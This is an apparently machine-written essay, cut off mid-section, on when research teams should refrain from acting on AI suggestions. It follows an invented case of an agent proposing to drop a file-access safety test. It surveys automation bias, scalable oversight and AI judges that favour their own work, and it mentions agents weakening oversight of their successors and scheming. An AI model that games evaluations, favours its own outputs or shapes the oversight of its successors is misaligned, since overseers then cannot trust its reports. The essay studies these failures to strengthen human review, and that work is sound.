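# When researchers should not act on an AI system's suggestions, even if they expect to follow them

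## What it means to be free to ignore an AI's suggestion

Researchers now ask AI systems for advice on matters that they used to settle among themselves, such as which experiment to run next or which step of a procedure to cut. Here, "suggestion", "recommendation" and "advice" all mean any AI output that proposes what a researcher should do, choose or conclude. Researchers are usually free to ignore such suggestions. Psychologists and engineers have studied people in a similar position since at least the 1980s, first in industrial plants and cockpits and more recently in software development, and much of their work suggests that people can end up free to ignore a suggestion in name only. The practical question for research teams is when to bar themselves from acting on a suggestion until they have a reason of their own, instead of relying on their right to say no.

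Suppose an AI company's language model has to pass twelve safety tests before each release. The tests take nine days in total, and management wants to cut that to six. The team training the model asks an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks over many steps with tools such as a code editor or a browser, to read the logs of the last fourteen releases and propose what to cut. The team leader writes in the project plan that the proposal is advisory and that the team may ignore it, but she privately expects to follow it. Nobody on the team has read all the logs, the deadline is Friday, and the agent's earlier proposals worked out well.

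The agent proposes dropping the file-access test, a three-day exercise that checks whether the model opens or changes files outside its task. Its stated reason is that the test is redundant, since in fourteen releases every model that failed it also failed the permissions test, which takes two hours. The proposal may be right, but the logs can't show whether the two tests measure the same fault, or whether they measure different faults and no model so far has had the one that only the longer test can catch.

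### Permission to refuse and the ability to refuse

The line in the project plan gives the team formal discretion, which is permission to reject a suggestion, written in a rule, contract or job description. Practical discretion is a real chance of rejecting a bad suggestion, given the person's time, knowledge, incentives and habits. The leader has plenty of formal discretion but little practical discretion. To reject the proposal on good grounds, she would have to find out whether the tests measure the same fault, and she does not have the several days this takes before Friday. The engineer who designed the file-access test has moved to another team. If she keeps the test anyway, she will have to explain to management why she overruled data from fourteen releases on a hunch.

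Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight. Governance frameworks, they say, list what overseers must be able to do but do not address whether anyone could realistically do it at each decision point. They also observe that an agent's user and its overseer are often the same person. The team leader who wants a six-day programme, for example, also has to notice if it is unsafe.

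Even with more time, she would have trouble knowing when to be suspicious. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) compare AI systems with older equipment. A radiologist who sees a patient breathing during a scan will pause it, because she knows the image will come out wrong. Most AI systems give no comparable warning, so people have to decide when to trust the output based on little more than a general claim about reliability. The agent's paragraph on redundancy would read the same whether or not the test is redundant. Buijsman and colleagues add that long reliance can lower people's confidence in their own judgement, which makes a justified refusal even harder. They do not think every such loss matters, since a programmer who can no longer code unaided may be no worse off if she produces better code with assistance.

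A researcher can follow an AI's suggestion and still be using her own discretion. She defers when she acts on the suggestion because the AI made it, without a sufficient reason of her own. Suppose the leader had compared the two tests in the spring, by planting faults in a small model and seeing which test caught them, and had concluded that the longer one could be dropped. If the agent then suggests dropping it and she does, she is agreeing with the agent, though an outsider who saw only the shortened programme could not tell this from deference. One way to tell is to ask whether she would have dropped a different test just as readily if the agent had named it. If so, she is deferring.

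Some cases are mixed. Suppose the agent points to a pattern in the logs, and the leader looks and finds it. She now has a reason to follow the suggestion, but the agent chose where she looked, and the pattern does not settle whether the tests measure the same fault. To find that out, she needs an independent check, one whose result does not depend on having seen or trusted the suggestion. She could use the planted faults, because her opinion of the agent does not affect whether the tests catch them.

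Deferring to the agent can be reasonable, since it has read more logs than anyone on the team, and a team that never deferred would get much less out of asking it. Deferring becomes a problem when the team also counts its right to refuse as a safeguard.

### Why the team's own prediction matters

The leader may privately expect to follow the proposal because she thinks it will be good, which is harmless if she would notice a bad one. But if she expects to follow it whatever it turns out to be, reserving the right to refuse protects nothing. A right to refuse prevents harm only when the suggestion is bad and the person refuses it, and that can't happen if she is going to accept any proposal the agent might make. The release then goes exactly as it would have gone under a rule that obliged the team to obey. She can work this out on Monday, before the agent has answered.

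A team cannot tell which situation it is in from how often it follows advice overall. If an agent makes a hundred proposals and five are bad, one team might accept all hundred. Another might accept every good proposal and refuse four of the five bad ones, so that it accepts ninety-six. Members of both teams could truthfully say that they nearly always follow the agent, but the first team lets through five bad changes and the second only one. A team has to predict what it will do when a proposal is bad. It can start by naming a proposal that it would refuse by Friday and explaining how it would recognise it. The leader could name some, such as a proposal to drop all twelve tests. Her discretion therefore covers absurd proposals but not plausible wrong ones, which a competent agent is more likely to make.

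Resolving to look hard at the proposal, instead of predicting her own choice, helps the researcher if it changes her circumstances, for instance by freeing two days for the work. Otherwise she will face the proposal on Friday with the same hours and the same knowledge that led her to the prediction. People do misjudge themselves, and she may find on reading the proposal that something bothers her, in which case the right to refuse is useful. But she has no grounds for planning a release on the assumption that this will happen.

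An empty right to ignore an AI's suggestions can also do damage. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column carried by The Straits Times, ends by warning that an illusion of human control can be more dangerous than having no control. In the invented case, a release committee could see the leader's signature on the shortened programme, take it as evidence that a person had examined the cut, and look no further.

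In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) make a similar argument. They hold that approving AI-written output without comprehending it is "meaningless", and that such approval cannot satisfy the 2024 demand by an international group of scientists that no AI system improve itself without explicit human approval. But refusal requires more than comprehension. The leader fully understands the proposal to drop the file-access test, but she doesn't have the days she would need to find out whether its claims are true.

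### How the problem came to be recognised

Research on how people supervise machines that do a job better than they do began long before AI agents. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examined process control in industrial plants, where automatic systems had taken over much of the work. Bainbridge observed that designers automated what they could and left the operator to monitor the machine and take over when it failed. Taking over requires skill, but skill fades without practice, which later writers call deskilling. Knowledge of the plant fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Yet operators have to step in when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation, and by then they are out of practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation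 would not have.

Her argument about monitoring is the more troubling one for the team leader. A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check it. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the person cannot follow its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they look acceptable. But if the company brought in the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear whose decision should stand when the two disagree. The human monitor, in her words, "has been given an impossible task". She concluded that the most successful automated systems, in which people rarely need to intervene, may require the greatest investment in training. She also doubted that paperwork keeps operators alert, because those who must keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are,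 and the same could be true of people who fill in approval forms.

The comparison with research has limits, because Bainbridge's operators might have minutes or seconds to act, while a research team could in principle take a week over the file-access test. Bainbridge ended her paper by granting that people who work without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers, but the leader's Friday deadline takes that advantage away.

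In the 1990s, as flight computers took over tasks such as calculating routes and diagnosing malfunctions, psychologists working with NASA coined the term "automation bias" for one way people fail to supervise automated systems. *Automation Bias*, a study of airline pilots in simulated flights by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, describes it as the use of automated cues in place of vigilant information seeking. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, separates the two kinds of error that result. People make a commission error when they follow an automated directive without checking it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it. They make an omission error when they fail to notice a problem because the automated aid did not detect it.

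The test team could make both errors. Suppose an engineer once noted that a discarded prototype passed the permissions test but failed the file-access test. The prototype never reached release, so it is not in the release logs. If the note is in the team's shared folder and the team drops the file-access test anyway, it commits the first kind of error. Now suppose another of the twelve tests has been running on outdated software for two months. The agent's answer covers only running time and does not mention this, and the team misses it because it no longer checks the whole programme by hand each quarter. This is an omission error, and the right to refuse does not help the team here because there is no suggestion to refuse.

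AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, studies a version of the same difficulty called scalable oversight. Bodkin and colleagues recount that Dario Amodei and co-authors used the term in 2016 for the problem of making effective use of limited human oversight in training. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) emphasizes that supervisors may be worse than the system at most of the skills the task requires. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the aim as a procedure by which a weaker system can reliably supervise a stronger one.

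There are several procedures for scalable oversight. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person judges the arguments instead of the task itself. For example, the team leader might have a second agent argue for keeping the file-access test. In recursive reward modelling, developers train AI evaluators that help people judge other AI systems. Process reward models score the intermediate steps of reasoning as well as the result. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) considers it premature to rank the three for agents in real use, partly because open-ended work often lacks the checkable steps that mathematics provides. Bainbridge would have recognised a further difficulty, which is that people, by definition, struggle to evaluate the tasks for which they need scalable oversight. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) therefore asks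 what an overseer should do when a system trained in this way appears to be misbehaving, since the overseer may be mistaken.

Any member of the team could settle the question about the two tests in a few days, so the invented case does not require an agent of superhuman ability. Bodkin and colleagues expect this to be the more immediate form of the problem, because AI already writes most new code at the leading laboratories and the volume of output threatens to overwhelm human review long before its difficulty does.

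### Refraining

Refraining means not acting on a suggestion until there is an independent reason for it or another person has decided. It does not require doing the opposite of what the AI proposes. If the AI suggests dropping the file-access test and the team refrains, the team keeps running all twelve tests while the question is open, and it may well drop that test a week later.

The difference between reserving the right to ignore an AI's suggestion and committing not to act on it matters most when nobody finds the time to think. A tired leader who has only reserved the right lets the proposal through on Friday, but would leave the test where it is if the team had committed not to act on the proposal. The team has to commit before the AI answers, because a plausible proposal with a deadline behind it is also a plausible reason to make an exception.

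The simplest way for a team to stay free to ignore an agent's suggestion is to write down which tests it would cut, and why, before opening the agent's answer. This guards against what Mitchell and colleagues describe as anchoring, the tendency to agree more readily with an AI's decision if one sees it before forming a view. If the team and the agent both favor cutting a test, the team can act on its own reasons, provided they were good enough to begin with. If they disagree, the team keeps the test and looks further.

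Alternatively, the team can read the proposal but wait for an independent check, such as the planted faults, before acting on it. This suits questions that a test can settle. For questions of judgement, it may be better to hand the decision to someone else, such as a safety group that is not responsible for the release date. The handover achieves little if the new decision-maker sees the agent's proposal first and has only an hour to sign off, because that person is then likely to defer to the agent as the team would have.

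The last form is not to ask. This makes sense when the team knows it could not ignore the answer and could not check it in time. But the team also misses any good ideas the agent would have had. For instance, the agent might have suggested that four of the tests share data they now load separately, which might have saved the three days without dropping anything.

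## What a person's approval adds to an AI's suggestion

A person's approval of an AI's suggestion shows that they had the chance to refuse it. How much protection this adds depends on how often they refuse bad suggestions. As an invented example, suppose an agent makes 1,000 suggestions in a year and 50 of them are bad. With no reviewer, all 50 go through. A reviewer who checks each suggestion independently and catches 60 percent of the bad ones lets 20 through. A reviewer who approves out of habit and catches 4 percent lets 48 through.

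A reviewer's general ability is a poor guide to how many bad suggestions she will catch. An excellent engineer who reads the same fourteen release logs as the agent will probably see the same pattern and draw the same conclusion, so she tends to be wrong when the agent is. A junior colleague who plants faults in a small model may catch more bad suggestions. Effort does seem to help. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than people who engaged with the reasoning.

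### When a check is worth its cost

Checking takes time, and a checker will sometimes reject a good suggestion. A check pays when

p · d · L > c + (1 − p) · f · G

On the left, p is the chance that the suggestion is bad, d is the chance that the check reveals this, and L is the loss the team then avoids. On the right, c is the cost of the check, f is the chance that the checker rejects a good suggestion, and G is the gain the team then misses.

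Suppose that 5 percent of suggestions are bad, and that a one-hour check catches 60 percent of those but wrongly rejects 5 percent of good suggestions, each of which would save ten hours. If a bad suggestion would waste 100 hours, checking saves 0.05 × 0.6 × 100 = 3 hours on average and loses 1 + 0.95 × 0.05 × 10 = 1.475 hours, so the team should check. If a bad suggestion would waste only ten hours, checking saves 0.3 hours, so the team should accept the suggestion unchecked. Checking is worthwhile when a bad suggestion would waste more than about 49 hours.

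The reviewer who approves out of habit does badly by this measure. Even if she never rejects a good suggestion, an hour of her time is worth spending only when a bad suggestion would lose the team more than 500 hours. The team would usually do better to use her hours to check a few important suggestions properly and admit that nobody has reviewed the rest.

The check takes longer for the team deciding whether to drop the file-access test. If planting faults takes three working days, or 24 hours, and the other figures stay the same, wrongly dropping the test has to waste a little over 800 hours before the check is worthwhile. A faulty release might well waste that much time, especially since the team would go on skipping the test in later releases until someone noticed.

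The hardest number to estimate is p, the chance that a proposal is bad. An agent's past record gives an average, but a proposal about something unusual may be far more likely to be bad. Some losses, such as harm to the people who use the model, also can't be measured in hours of work. The rule still helps show which figure people disagree about. Two engineers who argue over whether to check a proposal may agree that the agent is reliable and differ only on how much damage a mistake would do.

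### Why people follow advice against their own information

A careful reviewer who knows something relevant may still approve a bad suggestion, so a low catch rate is not always due to inattention. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) use a mathematical model of a person advised by an algorithm to explain how such approvals can happen.

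The main example is a judge who must either release a defendant on bail, which is the risky choice, or jail him, which is the safe one. The judge has watched the defendant answer questions in court, while the algorithm draws on a large database of past defendants, so each has information that the other lacks. The algorithm recommends release or jail, and the judge decides using both the recommendation and what she knows. She can make two harmful mistakes: jailing someone who would have caused no trouble, or releasing someone who then commits a crime or fails to appear. A judge who cared only about these harms would release the defendant if the chance that he would commit a crime or fail to appear was no higher than a threshold. The threshold equals the harm of needless jailing divided by the sum of the two harms.

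McLaughlin and Spiess then add the assumption that the judge suffers an extra personal loss if she departs from the recommendation and turns out to be wrong, but not if she follows it and is wrong. This shifts her threshold towards whatever the algorithm recommends.

The same formula applies to the leader of the test team, for whom keeping the file-access test is safe and dropping it is risky. Suppose that running a redundant test means a loss of 1 unit and dropping a necessary one means a loss of 9. She should then drop the test only if the chance that it is necessary is at most 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent. Now the agent recommends dropping it, and she expects that if she overrules the agent and the test proves redundant, trouble with management will add 5 units to her loss. Her threshold rises to (1 + 5)/(1 + 9 + 5), or 40 percent. Suppose she has taken the agent's advice into account but,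 because of a colleague's remark about an old prototype, still thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the test is necessary. She should keep the test because 30 percent is above the original threshold, but she drops it because 30 percent is below the new one. Her colleagues see only that she dropped it, and the information behind her doubt never affects the release.

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that as the extra loss grows, people follow the advice at least as often and their decisions are no better on average. When the extra loss is very large, people depart from the advice only if they are sure of the right answer. The effect is therefore strongest in hard cases, where nobody is sure. In extreme cases, giving advice can be worse than giving none, for example when a person has much better information than the algorithm but follows its advice anyway because the extra loss is so large.

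This last result suggests that advice can do harm even when people may ignore it. In the model, advice that a person interprets correctly does no harm on average if departing from it carries no extra loss, since she can use the information it contains and disregard the rest. If departing does carry an extra loss, the advice may do harm on average. McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a person who incurs a loss for any departure, whether or not she turns out to be right. She may follow advice that she knows is wrong. In the leader's case, this happens if overruling the agent adds the same loss as dropping a necessary test, which is 9 units.

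The extra loss can come from an institution. A hiring manager can explain a poor hire more easily if the algorithm approved the candidate. It can also come from the person's own psychology, since people tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain and may measure both against the recommended action. Abolishing audits would not remove that psychological pressure. McLaughlin and Spiess expect institutions to punish people mainly for taking risks against cautious advice, which would make judges jail too many defendants. A research team with a release date may instead feel pressure to take risks.

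Because advice can distort decisions in this way, the best advice may differ from the decision the algorithm would make if it were in charge. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, make the same point about sequences of decisions in which people follow advice only some of the time. One remedy is for the algorithm to answer "don't know" in borderline cases. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that if this answer does not itself put pressure on the person, some way of giving advice leads to decisions at least as good as either the person or the algorithm would make alone.

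The paper presents a model rather than an experiment, so it can show how the pressure to follow advice works but not how strong it is among researchers. The model also assumes that the person and the organisation agree on how bad each mistake is. If a leader cared more about a deadline than her organisation does, pressure to follow cautious advice might improve her decisions.

### Whether an AI's verdict should replace one's own reasons

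In the model, the leader's doubt is useful because she knows things the agent doesn't. Philosophers disagree about what people should do with their own reasons when a better judge has given a verdict. On the preemption view, the verdict replaces those reasons. On the total evidence view, people should give the verdict a lot of weight but still consider it alongside everything else they know.

Grundmann, in *Preemptive Authority*, defends preemption and explains it with an example. Fred sees some widgets that look red. A trustworthy colleague tells him that they are under a red light, so the way they look is no longer usable evidence of their colour. Grundmann thinks an expert's verdict makes a layperson's own evidence unusable in much the same way, within the expert's field.

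The main argument for preemption rests on the expert's track record. Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* sets out a version by Constantin and Grundmann. Suppose an expert is 90 percent confident of a claim. If a layperson gives any weight to her own evidence, she will reach a different figure, such as 85 percent. But she has reason to think that the expert has already considered that evidence and is better at assessing it. It would therefore be irrational for her to adopt her own figure, since she has reason to believe it is less accurate.

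The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects that people would do better to defer to an expert unless they are sure the expert is wrong. Hexsel, following Grundmann, replies that laypeople are often sure of things that are false, and that ignorance of a subject can make them sure. This is a good reply, and it applies to researchers too. A researcher's strong feeling that the agent has made a mistake is weak evidence unless the researcher can point to what the agent missed.

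But Hexsel limits his defence to people who know far less about the field than the expert does, and he allows even them to use their own evidence if they have reason to believe that the expert ignored it. A researcher who asks an AI about her own speciality usually does not know far less about it than the AI does.

It is also unclear which AI systems should be treated like experts. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, argue that AI can be a source of epistemic authority. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, agrees that some systems could qualify, but he thinks few current ones easily do. A system would need to stay accurate in its field and be checked continually, and users would need some way to detect its errors. Even for systems that qualify, Lange rejects preemption, in which users set aside their own reasons and defer to the AI. A system's success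 may lead users to assume that it has already considered what they know. And if the system gives no reasons, a doctor who sets aside her own has no others to replace them.

Lange proposes that users treat the AI's output as one reason among others. In his version of the total evidence view, a user withholds deference, or reconsiders it, in any of four conditions:

- the question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system;
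- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

Under Lange's rule, the leader defers unless one of his four conditions holds. Put this way, his view is closer to preemption than its name suggests. Under both views, she can use the engineer's note about the prototype, because it was not in the logs that the agent read. The views differ on evidence that the agent has already processed. If the leader reads the same logs and finds the pattern less convincing, a preemptionist would tell her to disregard her impression. Lange would let her weigh it in principle, but she would still defer if none of the four conditions held. For a research team, then, choosing between the two theories probably matters less than having people with the time and knowledge to recognise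 an exception.

Both theories are also about what to believe, whereas a team has to decide what to do. Even if the leader fully adopted the agent's 95 percent confidence that the test is redundant, there would still be a 5 percent chance that dropping it is a mistake. That may justify three days of checking if a faulty release would be expensive.

### Disagreements of different kinds

Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) argue in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* that doctors should first work out what a disagreement with an AI is about. They imagine a 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of gastrointestinal bleeding. A well-validated AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while an experienced doctor would rather monitor the patient without drugs. The system has compared this patient with many similar ones. The doctor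 can see that the patient is stable, and the patient has told her about bad experiences with blood thinners.

Here the doctor and the system have different evidence, which she can combine. Pozzi and colleagues suggest that she might settle on a short course of blood thinners, which she had not planned before seeing the recommendation. In another case, the doctor and the system might agree about the scan but differ over how much risk of bleeding is acceptable. Better scans would not settle that, because there may be no objective standard of acceptable risk. They might also disagree because the patient cares about things besides survival, such as understanding the options and having a say.

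Pozzi and colleagues reject any single policy for all disagreements between a doctor and an AI system. A doctor who always defers ignores what only she has observed. Letting her overrule the system does not tell her when to do so. Asking a second doctor takes time that a patient with a clot may not have, and the second doctor may favour yet another treatment. They also warn that a doctor and a system may agree and both be wrong. The doctor then becomes more confident because the system agreed with her, which Rosenbacke and colleagues call "false confirmation". A research team that examines its agent's suggestions closely only when it disagrees with them will miss these cases.

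The distinction is useful outside medicine. If the leader doubts the agent's proposal because of the prototype, she can give the agent the note or run the planted faults. But if they agree that there is a 5 percent chance that the test is necessary, and the agent still recommends dropping it, they disagree about whether releasing the model three days earlier is worth that risk. Having read more logs doesn't make the agent a better judge of that question, so its accuracy is no reason for her to defer to it.

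A doctor on a busy night may find a rule more helpful than this. Pozzi and colleagues decline to offer a standard protocol, and their case is invented, so it provides no evidence that doctors who sort their disagreements this way treat patients better. Compromise is not always sensible either, because if the test catches a fault that nothing else catches, running half of it may save a day but miss the fault.

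### The case for deferring to a better judge

On questions of fact, if an AI is right more often than a person, she will make fewer mistakes by always following it than by following her own judgement. Bjerring and Busch, whom Pozzi and colleagues discuss, hold that a doctor who takes her duty to the evidence seriously will adopt the verdict of a superior AI, although they worry about the effect on patient-centred medicine. EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* gives the most general form of this argument for deference, taken from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which is that humanity should defer to a superintelligence whenever feasible because its beliefs are more likely to be true than ours.

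The objection is strong even against a good reviewer. The hypothetical reviewer who catches 60 percent of bad suggestions stops 30 of the 50. If she also rejects 5 percent of the 950 good ones, or 47.5 on average, most of her rejections are mistakes. By accuracy alone, the team should stop asking her, because it would be right 95 percent of the time if it always followed the agent and is right about 93 percent of the time with her in charge.

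Her review is still worthwhile if a bad suggestion wastes 100 hours and a good one saves ten. The bad suggestions she stops would have wasted 3,000 hours, while her own time and the good suggestions she wrongly rejects come to 1,475. Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but in safety work a missed fault usually does more harm than an unnecessary test. The team would also lose fewer good suggestions if she treated her doubts as reasons to wait and look further, rather than as final rejections. If bad suggestions waste only ten hours each, though, the objection succeeds and the team should defer to the AI.

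An average can also hide the cases in which the person knows more. Suppose the agent gets 950 of 1,000 suggestions right, but 100 of the 1,000 depend on facts that are not in its logs. It gets 70 of those 100 right, and a researcher who knows the facts would get 90 right. If she decides those 100 herself and defers on the rest, she cuts the mistakes from 50 to 30, even if her judgement is worse than the agent's everywhere else.

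The gain depends on her overriding the agent on the right hundred suggestions. If she mistakenly overrides it on a hundred of the others, where she is right only 80 percent of the time, she adds about 18 errors. She needs a better sign of when to override the agent than her own confidence. The most useful one may be whether the agent had access to the information the question depends on, which a team can often find out without judging the answer.

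A team also needs to notice if the agent gets worse. Suppose an update raises the share of bad suggestions from 5 to 15 percent. A team that always defers will accept all 1,000 of the year's suggestions either way. The habitual approver will reject six bad ones instead of two, a change few people would notice. A reviewer who independently checks 100 suggestions at random will catch about nine bad ones instead of three. This is no reason to refuse any particular suggestion, and a team could defer on almost everything while it checks a sample. But if everyone defers, the team can judge the agent only by its past record, which may describe an earlier version.

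Sometimes the team can tell from the results that a suggestion made things worse. If the agent proposes a change to make a program faster and the program slows down, the team will find out without a reviewer. But if the team drops the file-access test, the logs of later releases will contain no file-access failures whether or not the models have the fault, and the team may take this as a sign that the agent was right.

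## When researchers should hold back

Researchers should hold back when an AI system's suggestion concerns the system itself, when nobody responsible can explain it, when they could not undo the result, when several analyses are defensible and they have not yet chosen one, when approval has become routine, or when the task exists to get a person's independent judgement. The arguments for holding back come from separate lines of work, including those on AI judges, automated safety research, statistics and software review. Each of the six situations has exceptions, and sometimes holding back is a mistake.

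### When the suggestion concerns the AI itself

Suppose the model the team is training will replace the agent that read the release logs. The proposal to drop the file-access test would then affect how closely people examine the agent's own successor. Suggestions about an AI's training data, its permissions or the score it needs to pass a test raise the same difficulty.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), several of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that using AI agents for safety research could go badly wrong even if the agents don't intend to mislead anyone. They consider a plan in which each generation of agents helps to produce the evidence that the next is safe. Much of this work has no clear test. For example, someone must judge what a good score on an honesty evaluation implies about behaviour elsewhere. People judge such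 questions badly, and developers train agents to win people's approval, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Some will also be unlike human mistakes. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model being examined. And because agents share weights and training data, ten reports that agree may be little better evidence than one.

Experiments on AI judges test the narrower question of whether language models grade their own work too leniently. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had twelve models grade answers against requirements that a program could verify, such as whether a piece of code passed a test. They measured how often each judge marked a failed requirement as met. On the coding benchmark, eight of the twelve judges made this error significantly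 more often for their own answers than for those of unrelated models. GPT-5 was 20 times more likely to make it for its own answers, but such errors were rare overall, since 97 percent of its verdicts were right. On a benchmark of simple instructions the bias was much smaller, and a majority vote of five models from different families reduced it further but did not remove it.

The conversation in which a model judges work also affects its ratings. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked ten models to rate actions either in a new conversation or in the one where the model had just produced the action. In their coding test, models rated a working patch above a broken one about 99 percent of the time in a new conversation, but only about 89 percent of the time when they gave the rating in the same response as the patch. Telling a model that it had written the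 patch made little difference. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that labels did affect ratings in a task with no correct answers. Judges scored a selection higher if it was labeled "self" and lower if it was labeled "other", regardless of who had made it. Self-preference disappeared when the judges could not see who had made the selection.

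Some of this apparent favouritism may have other causes. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) and *Play Favorites* (2025) both warn that a judge may score its own answers highly because they are better. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) took questions that the judge had got wrong and replaced its answer with another model's equally wrong one. If the judge prefers the other model's wrong answer just as often, it is probably uncertain rather than biased towards its own work. After repeating four earlier studies with this control, they attribute 89.6 percent of the measured self-preference, on average, to the judge's uncertainty. Only about half of the earlier results stayed statistically significant.

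A team can reduce an AI judge's favouritism with little effort by pasting the work into a new conversation, leaving out who wrote it and asking a model from another family. These steps do not help if the judge cannot do the task, and such a judge is no safer to rely on than a biased one. The team should also hand decisions about tests and permissions to a person who does not gain from a faster release.

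The exception is a known fault that can be measured well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents trained another model to remove such faults, and giving the agents a human-guided research direction did not improve the results. Holding back in these cases would delay the work and gain little. The same paper warns about faults that have no benchmark, either because they are new or because they were too minor in weaker models to justify one. The file-access test may be the only way to catch such a fault.

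Some researchers expect the exception to grow. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that AI companies have effectively admitted that they will have to hand safety work to AI once it can improve itself. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues that deference becomes harder to avoid as AI systems grow more capable. But it also argues that success depends on the AIs not scheming against people, and it considers it safest to hand over only to systems a little above the minimum capability needed. This supports a deliberate handover based on good evidence, and the team leader does not have that evidence on Friday.

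### When nobody responsible can explain it

Suppose an agent suggests a new mix of training data, and the model's safety score rises by six points, but nobody on the team can explain why. The new data may have made the model safer, or it may contain near copies of the test questions. Either could produce the same score, so the team is unlikely to find out which happened unless someone asks why the score rose.

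In *Computers can help us to do science*, the astrophysicist Héloïse Stevance tells researchers to be sceptical of what they don't understand. When something works, they should ask why and then try to make it fail. She also warns of "intellectual debt", the specialised knowledge that others would need to understand a method's caveats. A team that adopts six unexplained suggestions may be unable to tell which one caused a later failure.

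Many people answer the questions they can and defer to the AI on the rest. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues reanalysed earlier work that seemed to show benefits from a simple method of overseeing AI, and suggest that this policy probably explains part of the benefit. They argue that it stops working as oversight when models improve. Suppose a reviewer knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions. She can correct the model while it gets some of those 40 wrong. Once it gets all 40 right, every mistake it still makes is among the 60 on which she defers.

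An hour's work may be enough to avoid acting blindly. Before the next training run, one team member can write down what else should change if the agent's stated reason is correct, and what should not. For instance, if the new data really made the model safer, the model should also do better on newly written questions. A full comprehension audit, in which researchers explain AI-assisted work to an auditor, would take much longer. Stevance also advises using the simplest tool that works, so the team could keep the old data mix if it does nearly as well.

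Researchers don't have to be able to explain everything they use themselves. They can reasonably use statistical software that they could not have written, as long as other people understand it, have checked it and will answer for it. When an agent suggests something new, there are usually no such people.

### When the result cannot be undone

A team that follows a bad suggestion loses only time if it can undo the step. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) therefore treats reversibility as the most important of its criteria for how far to automate software work. The other criteria are how much harm a mistake would do, how quickly someone must act, whether an independent test exists, and whether an adversary could shape the inputs or the action involves things like training data and model weights.

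Researchers also have a reason to wait when an irreversible step looks good on average. *Metis AI* (2026) recounts that the economists Arrow and Fisher showed in 1974 that keeping a choice open has a value of its own, which they called quasi-option value, if the consequences are uncertain and new information may arrive. Suppose an agent suggests deleting the raw data from old experiments, which would save storage worth 40 hours of work. There is a 5 percent chance that the team will need the data, and recreating them would take 600 hours. Deleting them now gains 40 − 0.05 × 600 = 10 hours on average, so the team might go ahead. But suppose the team will know in a month whether it needs the data, and waiting until then reduces the saving to 35 hours. If it waits and deletes the data only if they aren't needed, it gains 0.95 × 35 = 33.25 hours on average. If the month would reveal nothing,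 waiting would only reduce the saving by 5 hours.

A trained model is harder to classify. The team can retrain it without the bad suggestion, but only if someone notices the fault. By then the model may have produced training data for other models or graded their answers. Bowkis and colleagues point out that most sciences correct their mistakes through later experience, whereas a mistaken safety assessment can lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

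Often the team can make the step reversible instead of waiting. It can copy data to cheap storage before deleting the original, or try a change on a small model before the main training run. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into five classes by how fully people can recover from them. By default, the system asks a person before taking actions in the three classes that are hardest to reverse. Sorting actions this way takes care, because people who read a public message may remember it after it is deleted.

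Many irreversible steps are trivial, and a team shouldn't hold back from those. No one can unsend a message that says a meeting has moved, but little harm follows if the message is wrong. For this reason, *Can You Undo It?* does not treat reversibility as a replacement for judging severity. *Magentic-UI* (2025), a system for supervising agents, has a broader rule. An AI model checks each proposed action, and any action it flags as irreversible or potentially harmful needs human approval. This includes sending any email or submitting any form. The rule is simple, but it could produce so many requests that people stop reading them.

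### When several analyses are defensible

There is rarely only one right way to analyze data. Researchers have to decide whom to include, what to measure and which statistical model to fit, and different reasonable choices can give opposite answers. If a researcher sees an agent's findings before making these choices herself, she may mistake the agent's choices for what the data show.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave AI agents opposing beliefs on four disputed questions, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. The agents had the same data and the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously. Each ran ten rounds of ten statistical models and then chose one of the hundred to report. Agents with a pro-immigration belief tended to report that immigration raises support for welfare, and those with an anti-immigration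 belief tended to report the opposite. The gap between them was 72 percent as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views. A smaller gap remained after Miao and colleagues scrambled the data so that immigration had no connection to attitudes.

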